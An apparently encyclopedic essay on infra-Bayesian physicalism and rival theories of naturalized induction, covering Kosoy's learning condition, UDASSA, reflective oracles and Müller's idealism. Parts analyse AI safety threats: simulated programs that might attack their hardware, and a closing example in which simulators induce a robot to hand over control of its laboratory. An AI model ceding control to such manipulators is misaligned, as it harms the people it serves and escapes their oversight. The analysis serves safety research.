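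*Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* announced the result in April 2025 and described it as a tight connection between two theories that came out of work on logical uncertainty. In a comment there, Kosoy explains that the prices limit every bettor's earnings by making the bettors bet against each other, as in logical induction.

The connection is so far one of method, because this market takes bets on observed outcomes rather than mathematical sentences. Every bet is settled at the end of its round, whereas a bet on a sentence might never be settled. The market also has no theorem prover and no rules for trading logically related sentences. Demski points out in *Market Logic I* (2025) that such rules matter, since logical induction arrives at something like ordinary probability only because it assumes classical logic, by allowing bets on every combination of sentences with "and", "or"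 and "not". *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* adds that a fuller treatment of logical uncertainty would need metacognition, in which the agent also reasons about its own reasoning.

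## What such an agent can learn

Appel and Kosoy's market has a proven limit on its prediction errors, but nobody has proved a comparable limit for a physicalist agent. The formula for the policy loss identifies the best policy under a given prior. It doesn't show that an agent with a finite computer can find that policy, or that the agent will do well if one particular hypothesis in its prior is true. A learning guarantee would show this. It usually takes the form of a *regret bound*, under which the agent's average regret approaches zero as it gains experience, whichever hypothesis is true. Ogren, who set out the 2025 revision, considers such bounds essential for proving an AI is safe, and thinks they might define what makes an algorithm an agent.

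### Irreversible mistakes

Suppose a lander has one attempt at reaching the surface of a planet, and can open its parachute early or late. It crashes if it opens the parachute late in a thin atmosphere, or early in a dense one, where the wind would carry it into the mountains. Either choice leads to a crash under one of the two hypotheses, and a longer mission would not help, because the lander can't try again after crashing. If the loss is 1 at every step after a crash and 0 after a safe landing, no policy can keep its average regret below ½ under both hypotheses, even if it chooses at random.

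Learning theorists call an irreversible mistake of this kind a *trap*, and usually exclude traps by assumption, for example by dividing time into episodes that each start afresh. An agent with a finite list of hypotheses can then choose among them as a gambler chooses among slot machines. It acts for an episode as if one hypothesis were true, records the loss, and gradually favours the hypotheses that led to low losses. A space agency with thousands of cheap probes could learn about the atmosphere this way, but a single lander cannot.

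In 2021, Kosoy and Appel expected that a physicalist agent could achieve low regret if some low-loss experiment, such as a pressure reading before the descent, revealed the true hypothesis. That would not cover worlds where only the landing itself would reveal it.

### Learning mathematics instead of physics

In later notes on the framework, Kosoy proposed a learning guarantee that can hold even when the environment contains traps. The agent keeps a fixed prior about the physical world and has to learn only about computable mathematics. A wrong guess about a program's output does no lasting damage, because the agent can run the program and correct the guess. Kosoy argues that learning is therefore possible given enough computing power, as long as one can ignore the side effects of running programs.

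With a fixed physical prior, the expected loss of a plan is a mathematical fact. Suppose the lander's prior gives a dense atmosphere a probability of 0.7 and a thin one 0.3. The probability that a given plan ends in a crash under this prior is then the result of a long calculation. An agent that learns enough mathematics therefore learns which plan its prior favours, and so comes close to doing what a Bayesian planner with unlimited computing power would do.

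The agent can still learn about the planet, because a plan can depend on observations. "Measure the pressure, and open the parachute early if it is low" is a single plan. If the lander has no barometer, the best plan is to open the parachute late, which fails with probability 0.3. This plan still meets the guarantee, since no amount of calculation could have improved on it. But an agent with a foolish prior could also meet the guarantee and crash every time, so the proposal depends more heavily on the choice of prior, and the 2021 paper did not supply one.

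The agent's beliefs now have two parts. A mathematical hypothesis Ψ is a belief over Γ alone. The physical prior ξ gives, for each computational universe y, a belief about the manifest facts α. Together they give a belief Λ over pairs (y, α). Kosoy requires Λ to be a computationalist hypothesis in the sense of the 2025 revision, so under Ψ the agent can't be confident of a product that nothing in the world computes. The agent can still learn the product by calculating it, because the world then runs the multiplication. Kosoy leaves open whether the theory should also allow beliefs that do not split into these two parts.

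### Simulator, Learner and Controller

Kosoy divides the agent into three modules:

- The *Simulator* is a universal computer for thought experiments. It starts and stops programs on command and reports their results.
- The *Learner* is the machine learning algorithm, and the guarantee is about its behaviour. It decides which programs the Simulator should run.
- The *Controller* is a universal computer connected to the agent's sensors and motors. It runs a program that the Learner writes for it.

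In the training phase, which lasts τ steps, the Learner exchanges messages with the Simulator and sends the Controller one symbol per step. Together, these symbols make up a program. In the deployment phase, the Controller runs this program to turn observations into actions. For the lander, training would consist of simulated descents before launch, and deployment would be the real descent.

An agent in Turing reinforcement learning could mix calculation and action in any order. The Learner here receives no outside observations and controls no motors, so only the side effects of its calculations could do irreversible harm during training.

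Kosoy calls τ *computational time*, though it could stand for some other measure of computing resources. A policy now gives probabilities for the Learner's next messages based on the messages so far. A *metapolicy* μ supplies a policy μ_τ for every amount of training τ. The Learner obtains its own code by quining, as before. Kosoy also assumes that the Simulator can run any program, and that any program that halts will run quickly once τ is large enough.

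### The learning condition

The condition compares the Learner with one that knew the mathematical hypothesis Ψ from the start. Let l_τ(α) be a loss between 0 and 1. The metapolicy μ meets the condition for Ψ if

Σ Λ(l_τ | μ) ≤ Σ [ min_π Λ(l_τ · χ_C(π,τ)) + Λ(χ_E(τ)) · ε(Ψ, N) ],

where both sums run over τ = 0, 1, …, N − 1. The left side is the Learner's loss, calculated with some leniency.

N is now a limit on training time, and the sums cover agents with every amount of training below it. An agent with little training will do badly, but this hardly affects the average if agents with more training do well.

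The comparison policy is π. C(π, τ) is the set of computational universes in which the Learner follows μ for every training time shorter than τ and the agent follows π when the training time is τ. The function χ_C(π,τ) is 1 in these universes and 0 elsewhere, so the first term on the right is the lowest worst-case loss that any policy could achieve under Λ. For example, if Ψ specifies how often each landing program fails, the best π writes the best program without running any simulations, provided the program fits into τ symbols.

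E(τ) is the set of manifest facts α for which the world contains at least one copy of the agent that has followed μ up to τ. By Kosoy's definition, α belongs to E(τ) if, for some policy π, α and C(π, τ) share no member. The physical world is then incompatible with the agent having followed π, so something in the world must depend on what the agent did.

This factor matters when the agent may not exist. If the world contains the agent with a probability of at most 0.1, even the worst possible choices would cause an average regret of at most 0.1, which might look acceptable. Multiplying ε by 0.1 makes the standard equally strict for the worlds where the agent exists. The factor is useful only with the 2025 revision, because with the original bridge transform the highest probability that the agent exists is always 1. Kosoy makes the loss depend on α alone for a related reason. If the loss also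 depended on y, the choice of policy could matter even in worlds that never run the agent, where the factor would allow no regret.

The bound ε(Ψ, N) must approach 0 as N grows. Suppose the agent certainly exists, and its loss exceeds the comparison by 0.5 for the first 50 values of τ and by nothing after that. The total excess is 25, so ε must be at least 25/N, which is 0.025 for N = 1,000 and 0.00025 for N = 100,000. A permanent excess of 0.01 would violate the condition.

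Kosoy expects ε to depend on the length of Ψ's description and on how much computing power, according to Ψ, it takes to run the programs that matter most for testing Ψ. The agent therefore doesn't have to learn anything about programs that never halt. Any hypothesis that sets a time limit for such a program is false, and if a hypothesis sets none, the agent may take any amount of time to learn it.

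### What the condition overlooks

C(π, τ) requires only that, when the training time is τ, the three modules together produce the actions they would produce if the Learner followed π. The Learner need not send the same messages as π. The comparison therefore ignores the side effects of simulation, whether physical, such as interference with other equipment, or moral, such as the suffering of a simulated person. Kosoy excludes these effects because learning takes unlimited experimentation, which is usually impossible if every experiment counts for or against the agent.

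The same requirement lets the Learner trust the other modules, because π applies only to copies of the Learner connected to a real Simulator and Controller. Likewise, under the fair counterfactual, the agent was not responsible for what it did after its computer gave it a false report.

Ignoring mindcrime is a substantial concession, since the framework's supporters count its automatic treatment of mindcrime as an advantage. Ogren also recognizes the conflict and suggests that a physicalist agent might have to ignore mindcrime on a single trusted computer to learn.

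Simulations could also contain programs with goals of their own, which might try to influence the world through the hardware that runs them. Kosoy thinks such a program is unlikely to learn how to attack a computer during training, because it has no access to outside observations. This is only partly reassuring, because the Learner's simulations are meant to show what would happen in the physical world, and a program inside a good one could learn a lot about computers. During deployment, the danger would come from the program the Controller runs, and the condition does take that program's consequences into account.

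The condition also ignores how the Learner's behaviour affects later stages of computational time. Each value of τ has its own comparison policy, and the Learner's behaviour at smaller values stays fixed. The Learner is therefore never penalized for how its behaviour with 10 steps of training affects the agent with 1,000 steps. Kosoy chose this to avoid traps in computational time, where an early choice would spoil everything that came later.

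The leniency on the left side of the condition is for random choices. It is defined by

Λ(l_τ | μ) = min_π [ Λ(l_τ · χ_C(π,τ)) + d(π, μ_τ) ].

Here d(π, μ_τ) is the total variation distance between the distributions of messages the two policies would lead to, maximized over the Simulator's replies. If the Learner's policy has a loss of 0.9, but a policy at distance 0.001 has a loss of 0.2, the Learner's loss counts as at most 0.201.

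Random choices are often necessary for learning. Suppose a landing program crashes in 10% of a million simulated wind patterns, and the Learner has time to test 100 of them. If it always tests the same 100, in the worst case all the crashes are among the patterns it never tests. If it picks 100 at random, the probability that it sees no crash is about 0.9^100, or 1 in 38,000.

But if the world runs a million copies of the agent and each draws its own sample, about 27 will see no crash. A loss function sensitive to a single bad landing could then be high no matter how carefully the agent samples. Kosoy added the leniency so that such rare errors would not make learning impossible.

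This way of counting loss can be too generous when something reacts to the agent's probabilities. For example, a predictor might punish any agent with even the slightest probability of cheating. An agent that cheats with probability 0.001 is then certain to be punished, but its loss counts as at most 0.001 more than an honest agent's. Kosoy considers predictors whose response changes at most in proportion to changes in the agent's probabilities, which excludes this one. Kosoy suspects that, after enough rounds with a predictor that meets this condition, the agent's behaviour would approach what *functional decision theory* recommends. In that theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure runs.

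An agent judged this way no longer follows the policy that looked best at the outset. Kosoy defends this departure with an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky called a decision problem fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent decides, not on how it decides. Kosoy regards the side effects of thinking as part of how the agent decides, and argues that the condition should likewise apply to the agent's decisions rather than to the probabilities it gave them.

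### A physical prior with two oracles

Kosoy also sketched a physical prior modelled on Solomonoff's. Each hypothesis is a machine with access to two oracles, one for the true computational universe y and one for a second universe y′. The machine must decide whether y′ belongs to the manifest facts α, and it may output "no" only if it has made at least one query on which the oracles differed.

For example, a machine that describes a working calculator queries both oracles for 47 × 83 and outputs "no" if they disagree. The set α contains only universes with the correct product, so the world runs the multiplication. A machine that describes a stuck calculator never queries the product, so α contains universes with either candidate product.

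The machine also has two tapes. One contains random bits. If the machine uses them to compare the answers with probability 0.3 and output "yes" otherwise, the program runs with probability 0.3. The other tape contains "ambiguous" bits, about which the agent has Knightian uncertainty. If one of these bits determines whether the machine compares the answers, the agent assigns no definite probability to the program running.

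The restriction on outputting "no" ensures that y always belongs to α, because the oracles can't disagree if y′ = y. It does not ensure the other properties a computationalist hypothesis needs. Suppose a machine looks up program P in y and compares the oracles' answers about program Q only if P outputs 0. P's output then determines whether Q runs, so P should be running too, but the machine never compares the answers about P. Kosoy notes that adding possibilities can always repair such a prior, and that there is exactly one smallest way to do this.

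This is more specific than anything in the 2021 paper, and it describes manifest facts directly, without a set Φ of physical states. It does not settle whether physicalist hypotheses are shorter than Cartesian ones. A machine needs instructions about which programs to compare, and if the world contains the agent, these instructions must somehow lead the machine to the agent's code. Nobody has worked out how many bits that would take.

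### Repeated bets on a digit of π

Counterfactual mugging has a logical version, in which a mathematical fact replaces the coin. Suppose the predictor looks at a distant digit of π. An odd digit counts as tails, so the predictor asks the agent to pay, and an even digit counts as heads. The results below use the losses from the earlier example and count only the real agent.

| What the agent knows about the digit | Loss from paying when asked | Loss from refusing |
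|---|---|---|
| odd or even with probability ½ each | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| odd | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Suppose the predictor repeats the bet for every value of τ and uses the same digit each time. A Learner with enough training can calculate that digit. If the digit is odd, the comparison policy refuses to pay, and an agent that kept paying would have a regret of 0.2 in every later round. Since this regret would never shrink, an agent that meets the condition must eventually refuse to pay.

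If the predictor uses a new digit each time, the agent has no single answer to learn. Kosoy concludes that the agent will accept the bet. Presumably it can learn in time only that about half of such digits are odd, and paying is better under that belief. Kosoy suggests that the predictor could also keep each digit for a fixed number of rounds before changing it.

Abram Demski observed a tension between learning and *priorism*, the view that an agent should follow the policy that looked best under its original beliefs. A strict priorist would pay forever on the same odd digit, because it was uncertain about the digit at the start. But an agent that gave up priorism altogether would refuse every time it was asked to pay, since being asked reveals that the digit is odd. An agent that meets Kosoy's condition learns the repeated digit and still pays when the digits are new. Kosoy thinks this arguably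 resolves the tension.

This seems a sensible way to treat the two cases, but Kosoy has not stated exactly when a digit counts as new or when the agent's behaviour approaches the priorist's. The condition also does not constrain a one-off bet, because one round's effect on the average disappears as N grows.

### No theorem yet

Kosoy's condition defines what it would mean for a physicalist agent to learn, but nobody has proved that any Learner meets it. In April 2025 Ogren called the missing connection to learning theory the biggest hole in the framework, and thought that filling it would require both a definition of physicalist regret that makes learning possible and proofs of regret bounds. Kosoy's condition offers such a definition but no bounds.

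Regret bounds for Cartesian infra-Bayesian agents, such as the one for Appel and Kosoy's market, do not yet apply to physicalist agents. A physicalist agent's loss depends on α, which no sensor measures, whereas the agent in that market sees the outcome of every round. The Cartesian theory also has gaps. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian learning agents are "pretty weak", though it finds it plausible that the theory is a step forward.

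Kosoy points out that, even under a complete theory, an agent could learn that a program is running but couldn't confidently learn that a program is not running. If a display reliably shows the product of any two numbers the agent enters, the agent has strong evidence that something is multiplying them. If the display is stuck, the chip behind it may still be multiplying, or a computer on another planet may be, and no finite set of observations can rule out every such place.

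This limits which guarantees are possible. A regret bound has to hold whichever hypothesis is true, so no bound can guarantee that the agent will learn that a program isn't running if running it would leave no trace. The 2025 revision allows an agent to want a program not to run. Such an agent's confidence that nothing runs the program would have to come from its physical prior, which Kosoy's proposal leaves fixed.

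## Other proposals for induction without an agent-environment boundary

Nobody has proved that a physicalist agent learns better than other agents, so a comparison with rival theories has to rest mainly on how each theory is built. The theories differ in what a hypothesis describes, how the agent locates itself within a hypothesis, how many bits it needs to do so, and what their authors have proved.

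### The problem as MIRI stated it

In his 2014 LessWrong sequence, Bensinger uses Solomonoff induction as the standard example of Cartesian reasoning. Solomonoff's predictor can learn a pattern in a sequence of colours, but it cannot treat its own calculations as events in a machine that someone could repaint or switch off.

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, developed this complaint into a specification of what a solution would need. Solomonoff's problem consists of a set of environments (all computer programs), a score for predictions, and a distribution that favours short programs. Soares argued that naturalized induction needs a counterpart to each, and that nobody had any of the three. It would be strange to test an agent against all programs, since almost none of them contain it, but there was no definition of what it means for a program to "embed"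 an algorithm. Scoring is also unclear, because an embedded agent can build new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict. A simplicity distribution would have to cover every way reality might be, including ways that present-day physics rules out.

Limiting Solomonoff's predictor to programs that run for at most t steps between observations does not help. Checking these programs takes the predictor more than t steps, so any world that contains it also runs for more than t steps. The predictor therefore assigns its own existence a probability of zero.

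Soares also described a game that the Cartesian model cannot represent, because the reward depends on how the agent thinks as well as on what it does. A box contains ten prizes, and the agent may take one. It can get all ten by cracking the box open, but this requires a lot of computation, and the box destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent.

In physicalism, the bridge transform answers Soares's question about embedding by defining what it means for a world to run the agent's code. The policy loss provides a score, but the 2021 paper supplied no distribution. The game is harder because a policy specifies only outputs. A physicalist hypothesis can include the agent overheating whenever its code outputs "crack the box", but a hot and a cool method of calculating the same outputs count as the same policy. Kosoy's later learning condition ignores such side effects by design.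 *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the same problems, adds that an agent consists of parts that can change and can work against each other, whereas physicalism treats the agent as a single fixed program.

### An environment that computes the agent

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, had already removed the boundary completely. In their model, the environment stores the agent's program, can rewrite it, and also carries out its computations. Let π_t be the contents of the agent's memory at step t, including its program. (Elsewhere π is a policy.) The value of a sequence of such contents is

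V(π₁…π_(t−1)) = Σ ρ(π_t | π₁…π_(t−1)) · [γ_t·u(π₁…π_t) + V(π₁…π_t)],

summed over all possible π_t. Here ρ gives the probability that the environment produces π_t next, u is a utility between 0 and 1, and the weights γ_t add up to 1. The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest value among those of at most l bits. Without this limit, the best program might be infinitely long. The limit applies only at the start, because the environment determines everything afterwards.

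Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life. If l is 10,000, the programmer can fill a square of 100 by 100 cells. The utility is 1 while a certain pattern in the square, the agent's "heart", survives, and 0 otherwise. Gliders from outside the square can destroy the heart, so the best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average. Such an agent may have to learn to dodge gliders, but it need not contain any representation of itself or its goal.

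The programmer puts the agent in a known place, so it does not have to search for itself. From then on, π_t covers part of the world, and one can extend it to cover the whole world. The formula does not penalize bridge rules, but the same question then arises in choosing ρ. Orseau and Ring suggest thinking of ρ as a universal prior biased by everything people know, and admit that we lack insight into it. Soares objected that a theory that starts from such a ρ explains little about induction. Kosoy similarly criticized the framework as too general unless one constrains ρ, and later told Filan that the proposal had problems and "did not really take off".

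These criticisms seem right if the aim is to explain how an agent should learn. The formula is more useful as a standard that programmers could use to compare programs. Used this way, it also avoids a difficulty about self-reference, since the programmers only need to calculate each program's value and choose the program with the highest.

Their clearest mathematical result is that no reinforcement learner can do as well in the long run as every other agent in every environment. For any agent, there is an environment that reads its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent a reward of 1. Kosoy and Appel's policy loss avoids this problem by holding the code fixed and varying the policy. If an environment punishes the code whatever policy it follows, every policy has the same loss, and the agent has no regret.

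Kosoy, writing as Squark, tried to supply a suitable distribution in 2014. In *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, the designer gives the agent a rough model N of the universe, including the agent, and a timescale T over which to trust it. A hypothesis H of length L(H) that agrees with N for t(H) steps gets the weight

2^(−L(H)) · (1 − e^(−t(H)/T)).

If T is 100 steps, a hypothesis that departs from N after 10 steps keeps about 10% of its simplicity weight, and one that agrees with N for 500 steps keeps over 99%. The proposal includes N because nobody can program a machine without some idea of how it works. Kosoy conjectured, but did not prove, that below some critical value of T an agent trusts its own mind too little to learn anything. Infra-Bayesian physicalism later replaced N with the agent's knowledge of its own code, which is much smaller.

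### Weighing observers by their addresses

UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption") treats the observer's location as part of what is to be inferred, whereas Solomonoff's prior treats it as added complexity. UDASSA came out of mailing-list discussions among Wei Dai, Hal Finney and others, and Paul Christiano later wrote in its favour.

A hypothesis in UDASSA is a program that outputs an *observer-moment*, a string x that records everything an observer experiences at one time. The weight of x is Σ 2^(−l(p)), summed over the programs p that output x. Under UDASSA, you reason as if you had been drawn at random from all observer-moments according to these weights. A typical program computes a universe and then picks out an observer in it, so its length is roughly the length of the laws of physics plus the length of the observer's address.

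This gives sensible answers in some very large worlds. The weights add up to at most 1 even if there are infinitely many observers, so one can still compare them. It also helps with *Boltzmann brains*, brains that form by chance from random particles and last only a moment. A vast universe could contain far more of these than ordinary brains. But picking out one Boltzmann brain in a region with 2^300 equally unremarkable places takes about 300 bits, so each has very little weight. *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* uses the same argument to dismiss the worry that its agent might believe itself to be a Boltzmann brain. The argument is weaker if enough such brains have the same experience, because their weights add up.

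UDASSA's treatment of copies is stranger. Ten copies of an observer, with addresses of equal length, have ten times the weight of one. A computer with wires twice as thick can have an address one bit shorter, which doubles the weight of any observer running on it. Kosoy mentioned thick wires to Filan as another reason not to count copies. A defender of UDASSA can reply that it never needs to count them, because weight rises smoothly with thickness. But then an observer matters more for having thicker wires, which few people would accept as a moral principle.

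Algorithmic information theory guarantees that UDASSA's weights have a finite sum, and that switching to another universal computer changes each weight by a factor of at most 2^c, where c is the number of bits needed to translate between the computers. But if c is larger than the difference in length between two addresses, the choice of computer can change which one gets more weight. No theorem shows that observers should base their expectations on these weights.

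### Agents as powerful as their environments

Other researchers have focused on AIXI's inability to represent a world that contains another AIXI. If each of two agents predicts the other by running its code, neither calculation ever finishes. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed *reflective oracles* in 2015 to avoid this infinite regress. An agent can ask the oracle whether a program M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, even if M consults the same oracle. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below, but may answer at random if it is exactly p.

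The last rule prevents contradictions. Suppose M asks the oracle whether M will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Always answering "yes" would be wrong, as would always answering "no". But if the oracle gives each answer half the time, M outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, which is the case where random answers are allowed. A fixed-point theorem, of the kind used to prove that games have equilibria, shows that a single oracle can handle all such programs.

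Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles in 2016 to define a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are programs with access to such an oracle. The agent is itself one of these programs, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain agents like it. They proved that agents using a form of Thompson sampling in an unknown shared environment eventually play strategies where no agent could gain much by changing its own. Infra-Bayesianism deals with the difficulty of modelling other agents by letting a hypothesis leave their behaviour unspecified. Reflective oracles give a more precise account of that behaviour, but no computer can implement one exactly.

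*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends this approach by having agents predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each hypothesis then describes a universe that produces both. For example, suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each loses 0.3 if both cooperate and 0.7 if both defect, while a lone cooperator loses 1 and a lone defector loses 0. Our agent gives equal weight to a universe in which the other agent runs the same program, and so makes the same choice, and one in which the other always defects. If its own choice doesn't change these weights, its expected loss is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 1 = 0.65 from cooperating and 0.7 from defecting, so it cooperates. An agent that treated the other's action as independent of its own would defect, because defecting reduces its loss by 0.3 whatever the other does.

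These agents are part of the universe in the sense that they can learn about their own behaviour. But they still describe the universe in terms of their inputs and outputs, so they need a bridge rule to turn a physical theory into a hypothesis. Kosoy thinks that the two problems are largely separate. When Filan asked about agents that can read each other's source code, Kosoy replied that one could probably study them as several Cartesian agents, and that physicalism mostly provides something like a better prior. Physicalism would matter more for agents in different universes that try to bargain by reasoning about each other, because they have to decide which other agents exist and how much weight to give them.

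### Physics derived from observers

In *Law without law* (2019), the physicist Markus Müller starts with an observer's state and derives the appearance of a world from it. Müller calls this view *algorithmic idealism* in later work. It reverses the order used in physicalism, where a hypothesis describes a world and the agent's experiences are derived from that description.

An observer state is a finite string of bits that records the observer's current observations and its memory, conscious or not. Müller's single postulate is that universal induction determines the chance P(y|x) that an observer in state x will next be in state y. The chance is high if y has a short description given x. It is not a degree of belief. In Müller's example, an insect crawling over the edge of a table is likely to experience falling next, even if it is incapable of beliefs. The chance doesn't depend on anything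 outside x, so the theory needs no self-location or bridge rule. The number of copies of the observer also makes no difference, as in physicalism.

Regularities tend to continue because a state that breaks a pattern usually takes more bits to describe. Müller proves from this that it will eventually seem to observers that they live in an external world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. Different observers will also mostly agree about that world. Müller argues that the approach dissolves the problem of Boltzmann brains and predicts some basic features of quantum theory, including correlations that violate Bell's inequalities but can't carry signals.

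The theorems are about the long run, so they don't rule out individual strange events. In the towel example, the Cartesian agent mistakenly assigned a probability of about one in a thousand to an exception for black pixels. On Müller's view, it seems there could really be such a chance that the observer's physics will change when the towel falls. The theorems limit only how much these departures can add up to. Müller also treats P as a set of distributions that agree only in the long run, so the theory does not fix the exact chance of any one event.

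Müller's theory is about what observers will see, so it has no counterpart to a loss function and doesn't explain how to choose an action. It also can't easily express concern for things the observer will never see. Kosoy and Appel defined value over programs partly to allow such concern.

### One camera feed with two addresses

A hypothetical example shows how much these differences matter. Suppose a robot lives in a world whose laws take 400 bits to describe, and the bridge rule that picks out its camera takes 200. Elsewhere in that world, a large computer simulates the robot and its laboratory, and records pixels in a place that takes only 110 bits to specify. These pixels have matched the camera's so far but will differ tomorrow.

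Solomonoff's prior gives the camera a weight of 2^(−600) and the simulation 2^(−510), so the robot believes at odds of 2^90 (about 10^27) to 1 that it will see the simulation's version of tomorrow. Agents with reflective oracles use the same kind of prior and would reach a similar conclusion. UDASSA gives the same odds, but uses them to measure how much of the observer's weight lies in the simulation. For Müller, the odds would apparently be the real chances of what the robot experiences next, subject to the choice of distribution. A person in the laboratory would see the robot carry on as usual, while the robot's own experience would almost certainly continue in the simulation. Müller uses the term "probabilistic zombie" for a being whose own chances differ in this way from what others see.

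Orseau and Ring's answer depends on ρ. If ρ is a universal prior over the contents of the robot's memory, each program has to compute a world and then find that memory in it, so it needs the 90 bits again. If ρ covers the whole world and already specifies where the programmer put the robot, there is no address to find.

A physicalist hypothesis describes one world that runs the robot's code in both places. Both places run it on the same history until the feeds differ tomorrow, when the world will run it on two different histories. There are no odds on which of the two places the robot "is" in. Odds reappear only if the simulation is in another universe, because each universe is a separate hypothesis. The table assumes that the other universe's laws are 10 bits shorter and that correlating the robot's code with physics takes the same number of bits in both universes.

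| Theory | Odds for a simulation in the same world | Odds for a simulation in a simpler universe |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's prior | 2^90 to 1 | 2^100 to 1 |
| UDASSA | 2^90 to 1 | 2^100 to 1 |
| Müller | about 2^90 to 1 | about 2^100 to 1 |
| Orseau and Ring | depends on ρ | depends on ρ |
| Physicalism | none | 2^10 to 1 |

The physicalist robot can still be unsafe even though it has no odds. Suppose the simulators want it to hand over control of the laboratory today. If it does, the loss will be 0 in the simulation and 1 in the laboratory. If it refuses, the loss will be 1 in the simulation and 0.2 in the laboratory. A selfish robot that uses the loss of its best-off copy compares 0 with 0.2 and hands over control. One that averages over its two copies compares 0.5 with 0.6 and does the same. If the robot instead cares only about the people in the laboratory, and the simulation contains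 nobody but the robot, it compares 1 with 0.2 and refuses because of its loss function, not because of its beliefs about where it is.

### The case for keeping bridge rules

A defender of bridge rules can point out that a bridge rule adds a fixed number of bits to a hypothesis, while evidence keeps arriving. Suppose a rival hypothesis derives the robot's observations from a clump of dust and predicts each black-or-white pixel no better than a coin toss. The true hypothesis gains about one bit on this rival with every pixel it predicts correctly, so it makes up for a 200-bit bridge rule after about 200 pixels. A single image of 640 by 480 pixels has more than 300,000 pixels. The robot also doesn't have to start again when it discovers better physics. If quantum theory implies that the old classical description is nearly right, the robot can derive that description and keep using its old bridge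 rule.

Physicalism similarly needs c bits to correlate the agent's code with physics, so it saves only b − c of a bridge rule's b bits, and nobody knows how large c is. Also, someone about to enter a machine that copies people wants to know what they will see next. A bridge rule answers that question, while physicalism implies only that the world will run them on both inputs. Kosoy brought back a bridge rule for the user in transcartesian agents partly because people seem to think this way.

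This defence is weakest in the camera case. Both hypotheses predict every pixel, so years of matching images do nothing to reduce the simulation's 90-bit advantage. The robot may hand over the laboratory before it sees an image for which their predictions differ.

There may be a way to keep bridge rules and remove most of this advantage. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* notes that simulators can exploit the fact, which Solomonoff induction ignores, that its data is fed to a Solomonoff inductor with a particular prior. They need to consider only the places where this happens, while an honest bridge rule has to single out one camera from everything in the universe. A naturalized inductor could use the same fact. If only 1,024 places in the world feed data to such an inductor, picking one takes 10 bits instead of 200. This resembles the physicalist agent's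 search for its own code, and it requires a definition of what counts as running an inductor, which the bridge transform could provide. Simulators could still compete, because they can run inductors too.

A researcher could begin to settle the matter by writing the shortest hypotheses they can find in both styles for a cellular automaton that contains a working computer. Using the same programming language for both, they would count the bits needed to locate the computer's inputs (b) and the bits needed to correlate its program with the automaton (c). If c were close to b, the main argument from simplicity would fail. If c were much smaller, and remained so in other reasonable languages, bridge rules would seem to add avoidable complexity.

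Kosoy and Appel expect physicalist agents to learn faster, but a shorter description would not by itself establish this. The decisive result would be a proof that, in worlds where some early mistakes are irreversible, physicalist agents have a regret bound that depends on k + c, while the best possible bound for Cartesian agents depends on k + b. If Cartesian agents could match the physicalist bound by taking account of where their data goes, they would not need to give up bridge rules.
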